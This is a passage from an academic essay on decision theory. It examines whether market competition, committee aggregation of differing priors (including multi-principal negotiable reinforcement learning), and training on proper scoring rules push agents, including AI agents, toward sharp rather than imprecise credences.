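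If that is right, a capable sharp agent could learn from its record that it wins only a quarter of its bets with Omega, even if it never understood how Omega chose the questions. But long-run calibration doesn't limit how much the agent loses before it catches up, as Bob found when Omega turned hostile after 1,000 fair rounds. More computing power should reduce those losses when the agent studies something that doesn't respond to it, such as the weather. It helps much less against rivals whose computing power is growing just as fast.

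## Investors competing for wealth

An agent can fall behind a rival that never tries to exploit it, if the rival's wealth grows faster. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that competition makes firms behave as if they maximized their returns, because firms that do so prosper and the others lose resources. Lawrence Blume and David Easley call the same idea about investors the market selection hypothesis. If the hypothesis counts against imprecise credences, agents that have them should gradually lose wealth to agents with sharp credences.

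### Why wealth follows accuracy

In the simplest model in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley 2008), each round ends in state A, with fixed probability π, or in state B. A ticket that pays $1 in state A costs q, and one that pays $1 in state B costs 1 − q. All investors have sharp credences, and each one's utility is the logarithm of what it spends. They are also equally patient, so each saves the same fraction β of its wealth every round.

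An investor with credence p in A puts a share p of its savings into A tickets and the rest into B tickets. Each round therefore multiplies its wealth by:

βp / q, if A occurs

β(1 − p) / (1 − q), if B occurs

Because β and q are the same for everyone, they cancel when we compare two investors. If A has occurred k times in n rounds, then:

W₁ / W₂ = (starting ratio) × [ p₁ᵏ (1 − p₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ] / [ p₂ᵏ (1 − p₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ]

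The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the two investors thought the actual outcomes were. (Bayes' rule would reweight two hypotheses inside one agent in the same way.) As n grows, k/n approaches π, and the logarithm of the wealth ratio, divided by n, approaches:

D(π, p₂) − D(π, p₁), where D(π, p) = π ln(π/p) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a credence is from the truth. It is zero if p equals π and positive otherwise. The investor with the smallest divergence ends up with almost all the wealth. The price of an A ticket is the wealth-weighted average of the investors' credences, so it converges to that investor's credence.

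The result doesn't depend on logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that among equally patient investors who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend this to any economy with complete markets, where investors can bet on every possible state, as long as total resources stay within fixed bounds. Survival in these economies depends only on beliefs and patience, not on attitudes to risk.

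Patience can make up for inaccurate credences, because an investor survives only if no rival has a higher value of ln β − D(π, p). Here β is the share of its wealth that the investor saves, and D(π, p) measures how far its credence p is from the true probability π. If π is 0.6, an investor who saves 98% of its wealth and has a credence of 0.5 will outlast one who saves 96% and has the correct credence. Blume and Easley also find that among Bayesian learners whose priors include the truth, those with fewer parameters to learn have an advantage in the market. So competition can remove an agent with sharp credences just because its prior allowed for more possibilities.

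### Betting at a fixed price

An imprecise agent may not bet at all, so we need to compare abstaining with betting. Suppose a ticket always costs $0.50, the true chance is 0.6, and the bettors are too small to move the price. They maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth and spend nothing between rounds. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the growth rate of such a bettor's wealth:

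growth per round = D(π, q) − D(π, p)

A bettor's wealth grows only if its credence is closer to the truth than the market price is. The table includes a maximin agent whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.7. The market price is within that range, so the agent doesn't bet.

| Bettor | If the event occurs | If it doesn't | Growth per round | $100 after 100 typical rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.6 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | 0.020 | $749 |
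| Credence 0.2 to 0.7, abstains | × 1 | × 1 | 0 | $100 |
| Credence 0.7 | × 1.4 | × 0.6 | −0.002 | $78 |
| Credence 0.3 | × 0.6 | × 1.4 | −0.172 | Less than a cent |
| Credence 0.9 | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | −0.291 | Less than a cent |

The abstainer falls behind the bettor with the correct credence but beats any bettor with a sharp credence below 0.5 or above about 0.69. Selection here favors accuracy, and betting on a sharp credence that is badly wrong costs far more than abstaining.

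A maximin agent also has a guarantee that sharp bettors lack. Because it can always get zero growth by abstaining, any bet it chooses has an expected growth of at least zero under every member of its credal set. If the set includes the true chance, the agent's wealth never shrinks on average, whatever the price. With a range of 0.55 to 0.7, it would still bet, as a sharp agent with a credence of 0.55 would, and its wealth would grow by 0.015 per round, three-quarters of the maximum.

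Some professional gamblers are cautious in a similar way. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, who built a computer model for betting on Hong Kong horse races, staked only a fraction of the amount that maximizes expected log wealth, in case his estimates were wrong. At a price of $0.50, staking half the maximizing amount has the same effect as moving one's credence halfway to 0.5. A bettor with a credence of 0.7 would then bet as if it were 0.6, and their log wealth would grow by 0.020 per round instead of shrinking.

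All this assumes that wealth compounds. A developer who instead ran many agents for one round each and kept those with the highest average winnings would choose the overconfident ones. The bettor with a credence of 0.9 multiplies its wealth by 1.16 in an average round, compared with 1.04 for the bettor with the correct credence. Over many rounds, the overconfident bettor almost certainly goes broke, and its average stays high only because a few very lucky bettors would win enormous sums.

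In a real market, bettors also move the price. Suppose the abstainer and the bettors with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 each start with $100, and the two bettors trade only with each other. The price starts at $0.45 and approaches $0.60 as the more accurate bettor takes the other's money. In the end, that bettor has almost $200 and the abstainer still has $100. Once the other bettor's errors no longer distort the price, the accurate bettor stops gaining on the abstainer.

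### When maximin investors survive

*Living with ambiguity* (Condie 2008) studies maximin investors who compete with expected-utility maximizers whose beliefs are correct. According to *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity* (Beker 2016), Condie finds that the maximin investors survive only if the true distribution is in the interior of their credal set and they are completely insured, with the same wealth in every state. The abstainer in the last example meets both conditions.

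But everyone can be fully insured only if the economy's total output is the same in every state. If total output varies, which economists call aggregate risk, somebody has to bear the risk and is paid for doing so. Blume and Easley explain why a maximin investor then cannot survive in the market. If it keeps a safe portfolio, it misses the return that its rivals earn for bearing risk. If it takes on risk, it behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with wrong beliefs, because it evaluates its portfolio using the worst-case probabilities in its set.

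For example, suppose output is 20% higher in good years than in bad ones, and good years have a chance of 0.6. An investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs owns almost everything. An extra dollar is worth less to it in good years, so a ticket that pays $1 in a good year has a relative price of:

(0.6 / 1.2) / (0.6 / 1.2 + 0.4 / 1) ≈ 0.556

This is below the true chance of 0.6 and stays there however long the market runs. A maximin investor whose range includes both numbers holds a safe portfolio. The ratio of its wealth to its rival's falls at a rate of D(0.6, 0.556), or about 0.4% a year, and after 1,000 years is less than a fiftieth of its starting value.

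A sharp investor with a credence of 0.55 or 0.65 would disappear faster, falling behind by about 0.005 a year. Condie's result is therefore a reason for an agent to be exactly right, but not a reason to be sharp if it can't be exactly right. The result also matters more for agents that trade often, since trading software could complete in an afternoon the thousand rounds that could take farmers a thousand years.

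Condie's survivors don't affect prices in the long run, because they are fully insured and investors with correct beliefs set the prices. When maximin investors do affect prices, an observer can't tell them apart from pessimistic expected-utility maximizers, according to a published review of *Living with ambiguity*. So market data alone wouldn't show whether competition had removed investors with credal sets or just pessimists.

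### Investors who save more

In the working paper *Survival with Ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012) criticize this comparison. Condie's expected-utility maximizers know the true distribution and the maximin investors don't, so the maximin investors may vanish because of their ignorance rather than their aversion to ambiguity. The maximin rule is also an extreme form of ambiguity aversion. Guerdjikova and Sciubba therefore use the smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues, with its precise weights and concave function φ, and give every investor the same information and correct weights.

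Ambiguity persists in their model because the distribution can change every period. Investors can buy tickets on the state of the economy but not on which distribution produced it. An ambiguity-averse investor who can't insure itself fully then behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with two differences. Its effective beliefs are too pessimistic, which lowers its chance of survival, and its effective patience may also change. If its future is worth Vₙ under distribution n, which has weight μₙ, then:

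effective patience = β × [ Σ μₙ φ′(Vₙ) ] / φ′(v), where φ(v) = Σ μₙ φ(Vₙ)

Suppose φ is the natural logarithm and there are two equally likely distributions. Good years have a chance of 0.4 under one and 0.8 under the other, and the investor's future is worth 8 under the first and 12.5 under the second. Then v is 10 and φ′(V) is 1/V, so:

effective patience = β × ½(1/8 + 1/12.5) × 10 = 1.025β

The investor therefore saves as if it were 2.5% more patient. It also acts as if the worse distribution had a weight of 0.61 instead of 0.5, which lowers its effective credence in a good year from the correct 0.6 to about 0.556. Compared with an accurate rival, the pessimism lowers its growth rate by about 0.004 per round, but the extra patience raises it by about 0.025, so its wealth grows faster.

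This is because an investor saves more when it is unsure how bad the future could be. With this φ, ambiguity aversion falls as wealth rises, so the effect is strongest when the investor is poor, which keeps it from running out of wealth. An investor whose ambiguity aversion stays constant or increases with wealth doesn't get this boost to its saving.

In the published article *Survival with ambiguity*, Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) prove a stronger result for economies with large, persistent ambiguity. They define an investor's ambiguity aversion as −φ″/φ′ and prudence as −φ‴/φ″. If ambiguity aversion decreases as utility rises, and prudence is at least twice ambiguity aversion, the investor almost surely survives alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs. If there is also aggregate risk, the investor drives them out and determines prices in the long run. A logarithmic φ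 just meets the condition, because its ambiguity aversion is 1/y and its prudence is 2/y. The exponential φ in the earlier example of Elga's bets fails it, because both quantities equal α. An investor with that φ survives only if there is no aggregate risk.

This result disproves the claim that competition always favors agents who act as if they had sharp credences. But the surviving investors have precise, correct weights, so the result doesn't extend to an agent with a credal set and no weights. They also win by saving more, not by betting better, and a sharp investor who was more patient could do the same. An AI agent would benefit from pessimism only if it could decide how much of its earnings to keep. If its owner withdraws a fixed share of the profits, the agent has the costs of pessimism without the extra savings.

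### Markets made of AI agents

For AI agents, the selection result would require complete markets, a stable environment and at least one rival with correct beliefs. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) comes close to meeting all three conditions in small betting markets among copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.8. In one market, three agents bet for 40 rounds on a randomly chosen state. They all observed the same binary fact about the state, but with different accuracy. One always saw it correctly, another saw it reversed 10% of the time, and the third saw it reversed 25% of the time. The agents knew these error rates.

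In all five runs, the agent with the perfect signal finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth, as the theory predicts. The three signals added 0.693, 0.368 and 0.131 to log growth per round, so after 40 rounds the best-informed agent should be about 440,000 times as rich as the next. But that agent won because it had better information, and none of its rivals had imprecise credences, so the experiment doesn't test whether sharpness itself helps.

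Luck also removed agents that were just as well informed as the survivors. In another of Qian's markets, two agents always saw the same signal and should have ended up equally rich. Their final wealth clearly differed in two of the four runs Qian could score. Qian attributes this to the agents betting everything they had, so that one differing bet could ruin an agent permanently. An agent that held back part of its wealth would not have been ruined this way.

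Real environments are less stable. Suppose the true chance in the fixed-price example drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the bettor with a credence of 0.6 doesn't notice. The bettor now loses about 0.10 per round, so each round cancels the gains of five earlier ones. Grady and colleagues tested five leading models from early 2026 in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, where teams change over time and some are new to the division. The models built their own forecasts and bet at real bookmakers' odds, which included a margin of about 5%.

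Every model lost money on average over five runs, from about 8% of its starting funds for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, so an agent that never bet would have finished ahead of the other 22, six of which lost everything. The models' probabilities were also less accurate than those implied by the odds. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that it couldn't reliably beat the odds and cut its stakes to pennies. Later models may do better, but an agent without an advantage over the bookmaker would still gain more by not betting than by adopting a precise forecast.

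If no investor is correct, selection favors the one who is least wrong. Suppose the true chance is 0.6 and two equally rich investors have credences of 0.5 and 0.7. Their errors cancel, so the price starts at the correct $0.60. But the credence of 0.5 has a slightly smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, so the investor who holds it eventually owns nearly all the wealth, and the price falls toward $0.50. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate investor removes any accuracy that came from opposite errors canceling.

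AI agents may not have opposite errors to balance. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studies markets of ten language-model traders that keep their winnings from one question to the next. If the traders' errors were independent and each was wrong 44% of the time, all ten would be wrong together about once in 3,700 questions. Instead, the traders are often all correct or all wrong. When they are all wrong, no accurate rival can take an abstainer's share of the wealth.

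Complete markets are the least realistic assumption. AI agents that compete for users or computing power can't buy a ticket on everything that might affect their success. Blume and Easley show that accurate investors can lose out when such tickets are missing. Overoptimistic rivals may push an asset's price so high that accurate investors prefer to spend more now and save less, which shrinks their share of wealth. Blume and Easley also report that if total resources grow without limit, the shape of an investor's utility function can affect whether that investor survives, which matters if the AI economy keeps expanding.

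People who design these markets can also select against abstention directly. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a trading experiment with agents based on GPT-5.2. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded and put most or all of their money elsewhere, so the experimenter removed them. Grady and colleagues require at least one bet on every match day to stop models from sitting out the task. In both studies, the experimenters created the pressure to trade before agents could gain or lose money in the market by staying out.

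## A committee whose members hold different priors

An agent that consists of several Bayesian parts, or works for several Bayesian clients, may have imprecise credences even if each part or client has sharp ones. It still has to act as a single agent, unlike a market, where investors who disagree each manage their own money.

Suppose Alice has a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow and Bob has one of 0.2. For now, both want money in a shared account, and they trade from it only if both approve. They will buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains when its price is below $0.20, sell one when the price is above $0.80, and do nothing in between, as an agent with an imprecise credence spanning 0.2 to 0.8 would. Carr describes any credal set as a committee of probability functions that decides by unanimous vote, and Alice and Bob are an actual committee that decides this way.

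A credal set usually includes every weighted average of its members, but a committee of Alice and Bob has only their two credences. The missing averages make no difference to a vote between two options, because if both members expect more from one option, so does any average of them. They can matter with three options. If the choices are $10 if it rains, $10 if it doesn't, or a sure $6, Alice wants the bet on rain and Bob wants the bet against it. The sure $6 is best only for someone with a credence in rain between 0.4 and 0.6. The permissive rule therefore allows the sure $6 if the set includes the averages, but not if it contains only Alice's and Bob's credences.

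This kind of imprecision can arise even when there is plenty of evidence, since Alice and Bob may each have good reasons for their probabilities. Whether it lasts depends on whether they would do better by merging into one sharp agent.

### Two ways to pool opinions

If the members share their goals, they can merge by pooling their probabilities. The linear pool is a weighted average, like the one that turns a credal set into a single prior. The geometric pool instead multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1:

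Geometric pool: P(s) = Π Pᵢ(s)^wᵢ / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1

With equal weights, both methods give rain a probability of 0.5. (They don't always agree. For members at 0.9 and 0.2, the linear pool is 0.55 and the geometric pool is 0.6.)

Now a barometer falls. Alice and Bob both think a fall has a probability of 0.4 before a wet day and 0.1 before a dry one, so Alice's credence in rain rises to 0.94 and Bob's to 0.5. The committee can pool its opinions before or after learning about the fall.

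| Method, with equal weights | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The geometric pool commutes with conditioning, which means that the committee gets the same result whether it pools before or after updating. Updating multiplies every member's probabilities by the same likelihoods, and because the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the pooled probabilities by those likelihoods too. The linear pool commutes only if the weights also change. Alice gave the barometer's fall a probability of 0.34 and Bob gave it 0.16. If the committee multiplies their equal weights by these numbers and rescales, the weights become 0.68 and 0.32, and the weighted average of their updated probabilities, 0.94 and 0.5, is 0.80.

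But the geometric pool depends on how finely the members divide the outcomes. Suppose they split "dry" into "dry and cloudy" and "dry and sunny". Alice gives these 0.18 and 0.02, and Bob gives them 0.08 and 0.72. The geometric pool now puts rain at 0.625 instead of 0.5, though neither member has changed their mind about rain. The linear pool stays at 0.5. A committee that pools geometrically can pool at any time, but it must first agree on a list of outcomes.

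### Why different goals rule out a compromise

Pooling probabilities is not enough if the members also want different things. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that two Bayesians who differ in both their probabilities and their utilities have no sharp compromise, provided they agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prizes. If an agent has one probability function and one utility function, and prefers one act to another whenever both Bayesians strictly do, then its preferences must be identical to those of one of the two. The theorem concerns acts that yield a lottery over prizes in each state of the world, which *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* calls "horse lotteries".

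The main step of the reasoning is short. To respect every unanimous preference, the compromise must rank acts by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities:

V(f) = a Σ P_A(s) u_A(f(s)) + b Σ P_B(s) u_B(f(s)), with a and b at least 0

Here P_A and u_A are Alice's probabilities and utilities, and P_B and u_B are Bob's. In state s, the compromise therefore values a prize x at:

a P_A(s) u_A(x) + b P_B(s) u_B(x)

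An ordinary sharp agent has one utility function for all states, so the balance between Alice's utilities and Bob's would have to be the same in every state. But the balance is 0.8a to 0.2b if it rains and 0.2a to 0.8b if it doesn't. These ratios differ by a factor of 16 unless a or b is 0, in which case the committee has adopted one member's view.

A compromise is impossible only if Alice and Bob differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. If they had the same utilities, the formula would reduce to expected utility under a linear pool of their probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that it would reduce to a fixed weighted sum of their utilities if they had the same probabilities.

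Mongin (1995) reached a similar conclusion in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* for preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms. Under weak unanimity conditions and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules work, and under a stronger condition, no rule does. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* finds that when utilities can vary with the state but can still be identified, the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive.

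### A contract that settles bets

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, turned the shifting balance into a rule for a machine that serves several people. The people, called principals, want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that nobody could improve for one principal without making it worse for another. After a history of observations h, such a policy picks the action that maximizes:

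w_A P_A(h) E_A(u_A | h, action) + w_B P_B(h) E_B(u_B | h, action)

P_A(h) is the probability Alice gave to those observations, given what the machine did. The machine uses each principal's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action serves them. It also multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability they gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 4 to 1 after rain and 1 to 4 after a dry day. The same adjustment made the linear pool consistent when the barometer fell.

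Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain the rule with a robot that divides a cake. Each principal values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. In the original example they disagree about the cake's color, but tomorrow's weather will do. The robot looks at the weather and then compares:

| Division after rain | Alice's part | Bob's part | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
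| All to Alice | 0.8 × 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Half each | 0.8 × 20 | 0.2 × 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 0.2 × 30 | 6 |

This policy gives Alice the whole cake after rain and, by symmetry, gives Bob the whole cake after a dry day. Before the weather is known, each expects 0.8 × 30 = 24, compared with 20 from a guaranteed half. They have in effect bet the cake on the weather, although neither cares about the weather for its own sake.

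The rule makes them bet only if they disagree enough. If their credences in rain were 0.6 and 0.4, the weights after rain would be 1.5 to 1 and the robot would split the cake. A bet would be worth only 18 to each of them.

No sharp agent with one fixed utility function over who gets the cake would prefer this policy to all others. Once such an agent has seen the weather, its prior for rain no longer affects its choice. It would give the cake to Alice in rainy weather and to Bob in dry weather only if it valued those two outcomes equally. But then it would be indifferent between this policy and the reverse, which Alice and Bob each value at 6.

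The robot can also be described as sharp, however. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes the same policy as the solution to a single decision problem. In that problem, a hidden coin toss has settled whether the robot is in Alice's world, where her beliefs and utilities apply, or in Bob's, where his do. The starting weights become the robot's prior over the coin, which it updates by Bayes' rule. On this description, rain is evidence about whose wishes count. The robot has complete preferences and one prior, but it has no credence in rain that it could use separately from the question of whom to serve.

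### Is the agreement worth respecting?

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each expects to win it. If we can compare their utilities, the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the weather, and splitting the cake produces 40. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because a disagreement about facts and a disagreement about goals happen to cancel out.

In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argued for this reason that the impossibility theorems rely on a counterintuitive axiom. Their own condition requires a compromise to respect unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. This makes a sharp compromise possible, one that averages the members' probabilities and, separately, their utilities. With equal weights, the members' robot would have a credence of 0.5 in rain and split the cake in any weather.

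An impartial planner could sensibly decide this way, but Alice and Bob are choosing which robot to buy, and both expect to do better with the one that bets. Critch and Russell make the related point that people may share an AI system instead of each building their own only if sharing is attractive enough to them. So customers with different beliefs may favor a machine with shifting priorities over one with a fixed utility function.

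### Getting the members to agree, and to stay

Both sides find a bet attractive beforehand, but one of them loses. Desai and colleagues tested what happens to the loser in a small grid world. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. In fact, moves always succeeded, and the agent set off toward goal 2. Each successful move raised the first principal's relative weight by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successful moves in a row, that weight had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned toward goal 1.

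The principal that wanted goal 2 had expected a high reward until then, and its estimate now fell sharply. In a second run, where moves could fail, the first move failed. The principal that had considered failure impossible immediately lost all its weight and had no way to regain it. Desai and colleagues point out that a losing party may be tempted to stop cooperating. The contract therefore needs a means of enforcement, which may be easier to provide for parts of one program than for companies or countries.

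The principals also have a reason to lie about their beliefs. If Alice claims a credence of 0.5 in rain, the weights after rain are 2.5 to 1, and she still gets the whole cake. After a dry day, they are 0.5 to 0.8, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake. By her real credence, Alice now expects 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 28 instead of 24, while Bob expects only 16. Critch and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs. Human clients can't inspect each other's credences, though parts of one program might be able to.

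Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when the parts of a neural network would all gain by forming a larger agent. They model each part as a probability distribution over the outcomes it tends to bring about, and take the logarithm of an outcome's probability as its value to that part. A part gains from joining if:

E_P(log Pᵢ) > E_Pᵢ(log Pᵢ), where P is the pooled distribution

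Linear pooling provably never makes some parts better off without making another worse off. Two parts that disagree can sometimes both benefit from geometric pooling, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose two parts each give outcome X a probability of 0.9. One gives Y 0.08 and Z 0.02, and the other swaps those two values. An equal geometric pool gives X about 0.918 and the other two about 0.041 each. Each part's expected score rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because pooling shifts probability from the outcomes they disagree about to the one they both favor. Under a linear pool, it would fall to −0.417.

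In some groups, no choice of positive weights benefits every member. Yet a network that adds its components' scores before converting them to probabilities pools the components' distributions geometrically, whether or not the components benefit. It outputs one sharp distribution even if they conflict. Lee and colleagues don't claim that anyone can locate these components inside a trained model. Because each component's distribution represents both its beliefs and its goals, their results also can't show what happens when components share goals but disagree about facts.

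### Disagreements that no evidence settles

When members do share their goals, evidence may remove their disagreement without bargaining, as it can when they have different priors about what an urn contains. But this works only for questions the evidence bears on. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether a pause in AI development would help, but give the same probability to everything they will ever observe. Each observation then multiplies both their weights by the same number, so neither gains influence, and neither changes their mind about the pause.

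Bargaining can still produce a decision. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if claim H is true costs $0.40, and so does a similar ticket on an unrelated claim K. Alice's credences are 0.8 in H and 0.2 in K, and Bob's are the reverse.

| Purchase | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | +$0.40 | −$0.20 |
| Ticket on K | −$0.20 | +$0.40 |
| Both tickets | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

If each member can veto a purchase and they consider the tickets one at a time, they buy neither. Both would gain by trading vetoes, much as the subagents who shared a pizza did, and buying both tickets. An agent with a linear pool of their credences, 0.5 for each claim, would also buy both.

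If only the ticket on H is for sale, Alice and Bob have nothing to trade. Alice expects to gain from buying it and Bob expects to lose, so Bob has no reason to give up his veto unless he has already agreed to a contract that covers such cases. A committee whose members disagree on many questions of similar importance has good reason to agree on weights in advance and act as one sharp agent. If one untestable question matters far more than the rest, the members may never agree on weights for it, in which case the committee will keep the full range of their credences.

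## A forecaster trained on a scoring rule

A committee that never settles on one probability may still have to publish one if a weather service asks for a single number and scores it. Developers score AI systems in much the same way during training, so of the pressures that could produce sharp credences, training is the only one that every current language model has already undergone.

### Why log loss has one best answer

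Suppose a forecaster reports a probability q of rain. Under log loss, its penalty is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, adding and subtracting p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) splits the expected loss into two parts:

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the rain is and doesn't depend on the report. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which also determined which investors kept their wealth. D is zero only if q equals p, so the forecaster minimizes expected loss only by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.45, the expected loss is 0.688 for a report of 0.45 and 0.734 for a report of 0.6.

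A forecaster with a sharp credence p in rain minimizes its expected log loss only by reporting p, so log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. The Brier score, the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), is also strictly proper. If the forecaster reports q, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest only when q = p.

### What an imprecise forecaster reports

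Now suppose that the forecaster's credence in rain runs from 0.3 to 0.6, and that it chooses the report with the lowest worst-case expected loss. For any given q, the expected loss is a straight line in p:

−ln(1 − q) + p ln((1 − q) / q)

If the forecaster reports a q below 0.5, its expected loss rises with p, the probability of rain. The worst case is then p = 0.6, and the forecaster can reduce its loss there by raising q. If q is above 0.5, the worst case is p = 0.3, and it can reduce its loss by lowering q. At q = 0.5, the expected loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, whatever the probability of rain, so the forecaster reports 0.5. Reporting 0.45, the midpoint of its range, would give a higher worst-case loss of 0.718.

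This is an instance of a general result. If a credal set is closed and convex, the member with the greatest entropy has a lower worst-case log loss than any other report. For a yes-or-no event, that is the member closest to 0.5. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) traces the result to work by Topsøe in 1979.

| Credence in rain | Report |
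|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 |

A single sharp report is therefore weak evidence of a sharp belief, but a series can reveal more. When the barometer falls, the forecaster's range shifts from 0.3–0.6 to 0.46–0.75. The new range still includes 0.5, so the forecaster reports 0.5 again, even though every probability of rain in its set has risen. A sharp forecaster that started at 0.5 would now report 0.67. This is a small example of Grünwald and Dawid's warning that choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. But a forecaster that planned both reports in advance would follow a least favorable prior, and its reports would move as a sharp agent's do.

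### Scoring the range itself

A scorer who wants to know the forecaster's range could ask for it and score that instead. But it is hard to find a scoring rule under which both sharp and imprecise forecasters do best by reporting honestly.

Suppose the scorer uses log loss for single numbers. A report of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.611 if the probability of rain is 0.3, and a report of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.673 if the probability is 0.6. The report "0.3 to 0.6" must do at least as well at both probabilities, or a forecaster with that range would have a reason to report an endpoint instead. But the scorer can assign this report only two penalties, one for rain and one for dry weather, so its expected loss changes linearly with the probability of rain. At a probability of 0.5, its expected loss is therefore at most 0.652, while an honest report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693.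 So a forecaster with a sharp credence of 0.5 will report the range instead.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no scoring rule avoids this problem if an honest report must do at least as well as any other report under every probability distribution in the forecaster's set, and better under at least one. If an honest report only has to do at least as well, the only scoring rules that qualify give every report the same score.

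Earlier impossibility theorems rely on assumptions about how to measure the accuracy of a belief. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, list three:

- Continuity: small changes in a credal state make only small changes to its score.
- Extensionality: the score depends only on the credal state and on whether the claim is true.
- Admissibility: no rival state scores better than a probability function however the world turns out.

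Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler build on the theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that, under these assumptions, every sharp state has an imprecise counterpart that is equally accurate in every possible world. A numerical score therefore gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one to the other. Schoenfield and, later, Berger and Das extended the argument to scores that aren't single numbers. Given only extensionality and admissibility, accuracy provides no reason to prefer a credence of 0.5 to the full range from 0 to 1, even for a coin known to be fair.

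Avoiding these theorems' conclusions requires giving up an assumption. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane propose a two-part score that violates extensionality, so a credence of 0.5 in both heads and tails can count as more accurate when the coin lands heads than when it lands tails. The philosopher Jason Konek rejects admissibility. He designs scores for someone who cares more about including an accurate probability function in their set than about excluding inaccurate ones. That person can prefer their own imprecise state to any sharp one.

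Konek shows in his reply that accuracy doesn't automatically favor sharpness. But Builes and colleagues point out that the versions of his score that favor imprecise states never favor sharp ones, and can favor a range even for someone who knows a coin's exact chance of heads. A developer who trained a forecaster on such a score would get ranges whether or not the evidence justified them.

### Paying the forecaster from the decision

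Singh and colleagues avoid the impossibility by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user combines the members of the reported set according to some rule, acts on the result and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit. Announcing the exact rule doesn't work, because a forecaster who knows that the user will average the endpoints does equally well by reporting "0.45" or "0.3 to 0.6". The user therefore announces only how the user will randomly draw the weights for the members, and draws them after receiving the report.

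For example, suppose the user will put a weight of λ on the lower endpoint and 1 − λ on the upper one, where λ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The user pays according to the Brier score, and the forecaster applies the same λ to its own range when it judges its prospects. If it reports a range from a to b, its avoidable expected loss is the average over λ of:

[ (aλ + b(1 − λ)) − (0.3λ + 0.6(1 − λ)) ]²

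This is zero only if a is 0.3 and b is 0.6. Reporting 0.45 increases the penalty by 0.0075, so honesty is the only optimal policy, though by a small margin.

The method requires the forecaster to use the user's weights when it evaluates its own payment. A forecaster that keeps using the maximin rule will still report 0.5, because reporting a range makes the number it is scored on vary at random, which only increases its expected Brier loss. So the method reveals a forecaster's credal set only if the forecaster lets the user decide how to handle ambiguity. Singh and colleagues leave the method's use in machine learning to future work.

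### Training a model to report its own ignorance

Some researchers train models to output a probability distribution over probabilities, so that a wide distribution signals ignorance. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) finds that no reasonable loss function seems to reward a model for reporting this distribution honestly.

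The loss depends only on the report and on whether it rains. Two learners with the same average probability of rain therefore expect the same loss from any report, so the same reports are best for both. This holds even if one is certain the probability is 0.45 and the other gives equal weight to 0.1 and 0.8.

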